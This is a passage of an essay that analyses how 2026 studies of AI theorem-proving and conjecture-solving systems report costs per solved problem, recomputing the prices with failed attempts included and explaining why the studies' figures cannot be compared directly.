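The second term adds little to the price when p is close to 1, but makes up nearly all of it when p is small. With 3 successes in 44 attempts, there are about 14 failures per success. Other 2026 studies of AI in mathematics report prices that look similar to the May paper's, but only some of them include the second term.

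### Prices that count only successes

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The team ran the system on 353 formal statements drawn from Paul Erdős's open problems, and it resolved nine of them. The team put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem.

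This price covers only the nine successful searches, not the other 344. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the tractable problems took a significant amount of computing, but they don't give the total. If every search had cost $300, an arbitrary figure used for illustration, the 353 searches would have cost $105,900, or about $11,800 for each statement resolved. The true cost may well be higher, because a successful search stopped as soon as it had a proof, while an unsuccessful one could go on for 3,000 episodes, each a long exchange between the model and the Lean checker.

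The figure of a few hundred dollars also excludes AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that the system uses for parts of a proof. The team estimates that AlphaProof costs about $60 per problem. If that applied to all 353 problems, it would add $21,180, or about $2,350 per resolved statement. The figures also assume the standard rate for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, so any longer prompts billed at a higher rate would have cost more than the team counted.

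After each success, human experts checked that the Lean statement matched the original question. According to Aarhus University, its mathematician Gergely Bérczi identified suitable problems for the system, validated its solutions and helped write its proofs in ordinary language.

An average cost can leave out failures, as it did when Tsoukalas and colleagues compared versions of their system. They ran the simplest version 100 times on each of the nine problems and sorted the runs into groups. A group succeeded if any of its runs found a proof, and its cost was the total spent on its runs up to that point. The average cost therefore included failed runs in successful groups, but groups without a proof affected only the success rate.

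*h1* (2026), a paper on another theorem-proving system, uses the same convention so that its results can be compared with those of AlphaProof Nexus. On Erdős problem 125, all of the new system's attempts ran into time limits in Lean. With no successful attempt, there was no cost to average, so the cost comparison omits the problem on which the system did worst.

The simplest version also solved all nine problems that the full system had already solved. On most of them it cost about half as much as the full system, but on the two hardest it cost two to five times as much. Nobody ran the simple version on the other 344 problems, so it's unclear which version would have been cheaper for searching the whole collection.

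People can also apply a cost reported for one set of problems to another. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the OEIS, the encyclopedia of number sequences. Aarhus University puts the typical cost for both collections at a few hundred dollars per problem. In correspondence with Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI, the system's developers estimated a much lower cost for the OEIS conjectures, about $10 for each one resolved and up to about $50 for the hardest few.

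### When every attempt has a spending limit

A fixed spending limit makes it possible to work out what failed attempts cost. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave general-purpose language models the same 492 conjectures to prove or disprove, with a few simple tools and at most $50 for each conjecture. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resolved 26%, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%.

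The average cost per resolved conjecture was $6 to $10, and the most expensive success cost $47. These averages again count only the successes. To find a ceiling on the full price, assume that every failure used its whole $50. For Opus 4.8, the 345 failures then cost $17,250 and the 147 successes about $1,470, a total of $18,720. That is $127 for each conjecture resolved:

| Model | Resolved | Average cost of a success | Most the failures can have cost | Ceiling per resolved conjecture |
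|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 | $10 | $17,250 | $127 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 128 | $6 | $18,200 | $148 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about 108 | $9 | $19,200 | $187 |

The real cost was probably close to these ceilings, because most unsuccessful attempts ran until they reached the spending limit. GPT-5.5 had the cheapest successes, but Opus 4.8 has the lowest ceiling because it failed less often.

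A higher limit produces more solutions, but the additional ones are expensive. With a limit of $200, Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 29% of a random sample of 100 conjectures. It had resolved 22% of the full set with a limit of $50, so if it would have done equally well on these 100, the higher limit added seven solutions. The 71 failures could each have used another $150, or $10,650 in total, and the seven new successes could together have used up to $1,050 more. If the failures used the full limit, each extra solution cost about $1,500 to $1,700. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it fits Adamczewski's finding that multiplying the spending by ten raised the success rate by about ten percentage points.

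In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the main website on Erdős problems, used a limit of $300 for a much harder set of 68 open conjectures. They gave five models one attempt at each. Four models resolved none, and a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, at $218 and $247.

If the 66 failures had each cost $300, the run would have cost $20,265, or about $10,100 per resolution. Adamczewski and Bloom also give an expected cost of roughly $10,000. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two successes. A 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.4% to 10%, which implies a cost of about $3,000 to $84,000 per resolution.

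The actual bill was higher. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-6 Astra's prices at the time of the run, so the researchers used those of an older model, and the real prices turned out to be about twice as high. The failed attempts that reached the $300 limit at the older model's prices actually cost $545 to $572 each. A separate attempt disproved a third conjecture before reaching the limit, but the researchers didn't count it because it cost $405 at the real prices. With 65 failures at the real prices, the run cost $36,000 to $38,000, or $12,000 to $13,000 for each of the three resolutions.

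They also made more attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures, some of them several times, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 per resolved conjecture. The 14 successful attempts together cost $4,566, about 2% of the total. Reporting only the cheapest success for each resolved conjecture would give an average of $317.

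Results differed even more sharply between conjectures than the average shows. The model resolved problem 74 in all six attempts, for $47 to $271 each, and problem 126 in all four, for $154 to $249 each. For 56 others, 172 completed attempts produced nothing. So $10,000 is the average cost per resolution across the whole list, and spending that much on one chosen problem might well achieve nothing.

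### Why the prices are not comparable

The same accounting gives these figures for the four studies:

| Study | Solved | Success rate | Price as reported | Price per solution with failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhan and colleagues | 3 of 44 | 7% | $15–30 per attempt | $220–440 |
| Adamczewski | 108–147 of 492 | 22–30% | $6–10 per success | at most $127–187 |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 9 of 353 | 2.5% | a few hundred dollars per success | not reported; about $11,800 if each attempt cost $300 |
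| Adamczewski and Bloom | 2 of 68 | 3% | at most $300 per attempt | about $10,100 |

The last column treats failures the same way across the studies, but the studies spent their money on different things. The figures therefore don't show that the May search was 25 times as efficient as GPT-6 Astra.

Each study chose its problems differently. Bhan and colleagues took a block of neighbouring entries in a table. Tsoukalas and colleagues took every Erdős statement that volunteers had already written in Lean. For the OEIS set, they had a language model pick conjectures that were interesting but not famous and looked suited to automated proof. Nearly half of these concern sequences whose OEIS entries list no links or references. Bloom instead chose the most difficult and interesting of 652 open Erdős problems. A proof or disproof of each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. *From Solvers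 to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns that a problem's obscurity is not a measure of its difficulty, so the low price of the OEIS proofs may partly reflect how few people had tried them.

Two of Bloom's 68 conjectures are closely related to the Zarankiewicz problem. Problem 714 asks whether graphs without a K_{r,r} can always have on the order of n^(2 − 1/r) edges, the growth rate in the Kővári–Sós–Turán theorem. None of the five models settled it. Problem 571 asks whether every rational exponent from 1 up to 2 gives the growth rate for some forbidden bipartite graph. GPT-6 Astra proved that it does, in one of three attempts, for $617. A price per problem counts each of these questions the same as a case in the May paper, although they concern tables of every size and the case concerns a single table.

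The cost also depends on the kind of answer required. A search for matrices nearly always yields at least a lower bound, whereas a Lean proof that is only mostly complete still fails. The model must also write out every step in a form the checker accepts, and sometimes prove standard results that Lean's library lacks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* lists this as an additional burden on the models. It could raise the price of a theorem above the cost of finding the idea behind it. The Zarankiewicz price would also rise if the search had to prove its own upper bounds in Lean.

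Checking a matrix leaves little to interpret. A checked Lean proof is just as certain, but the formal statement may differ from the question mathematicians had in mind. The nine Erdős statements AlphaProof Nexus resolved belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of these as unambiguously resolved. Dividing the illustrative $105,900 by four instead of nine raises the price from about $11,800 to about $26,500. In the OEIS study, a second proof checker accepted 144 of Opus 4.8's results instead of 147, mainly because of defects in a few formal statements, which raises the ceiling only from $127 to $131.

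The work that follows a solution also differs. A new Zarankiewicz value is one number in a table. For the Erdős resolutions, Bloom wrote informal explanations, which he describes as placeholders until experts prepare full papers. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, a message to a mailing list about number sequences, Adamczewski describes archiving the Lean proofs and supplying plain-language versions, while a volunteer, Michael De Vlieger, had begun recording the results in the encyclopedia. None of the four prices includes this work.
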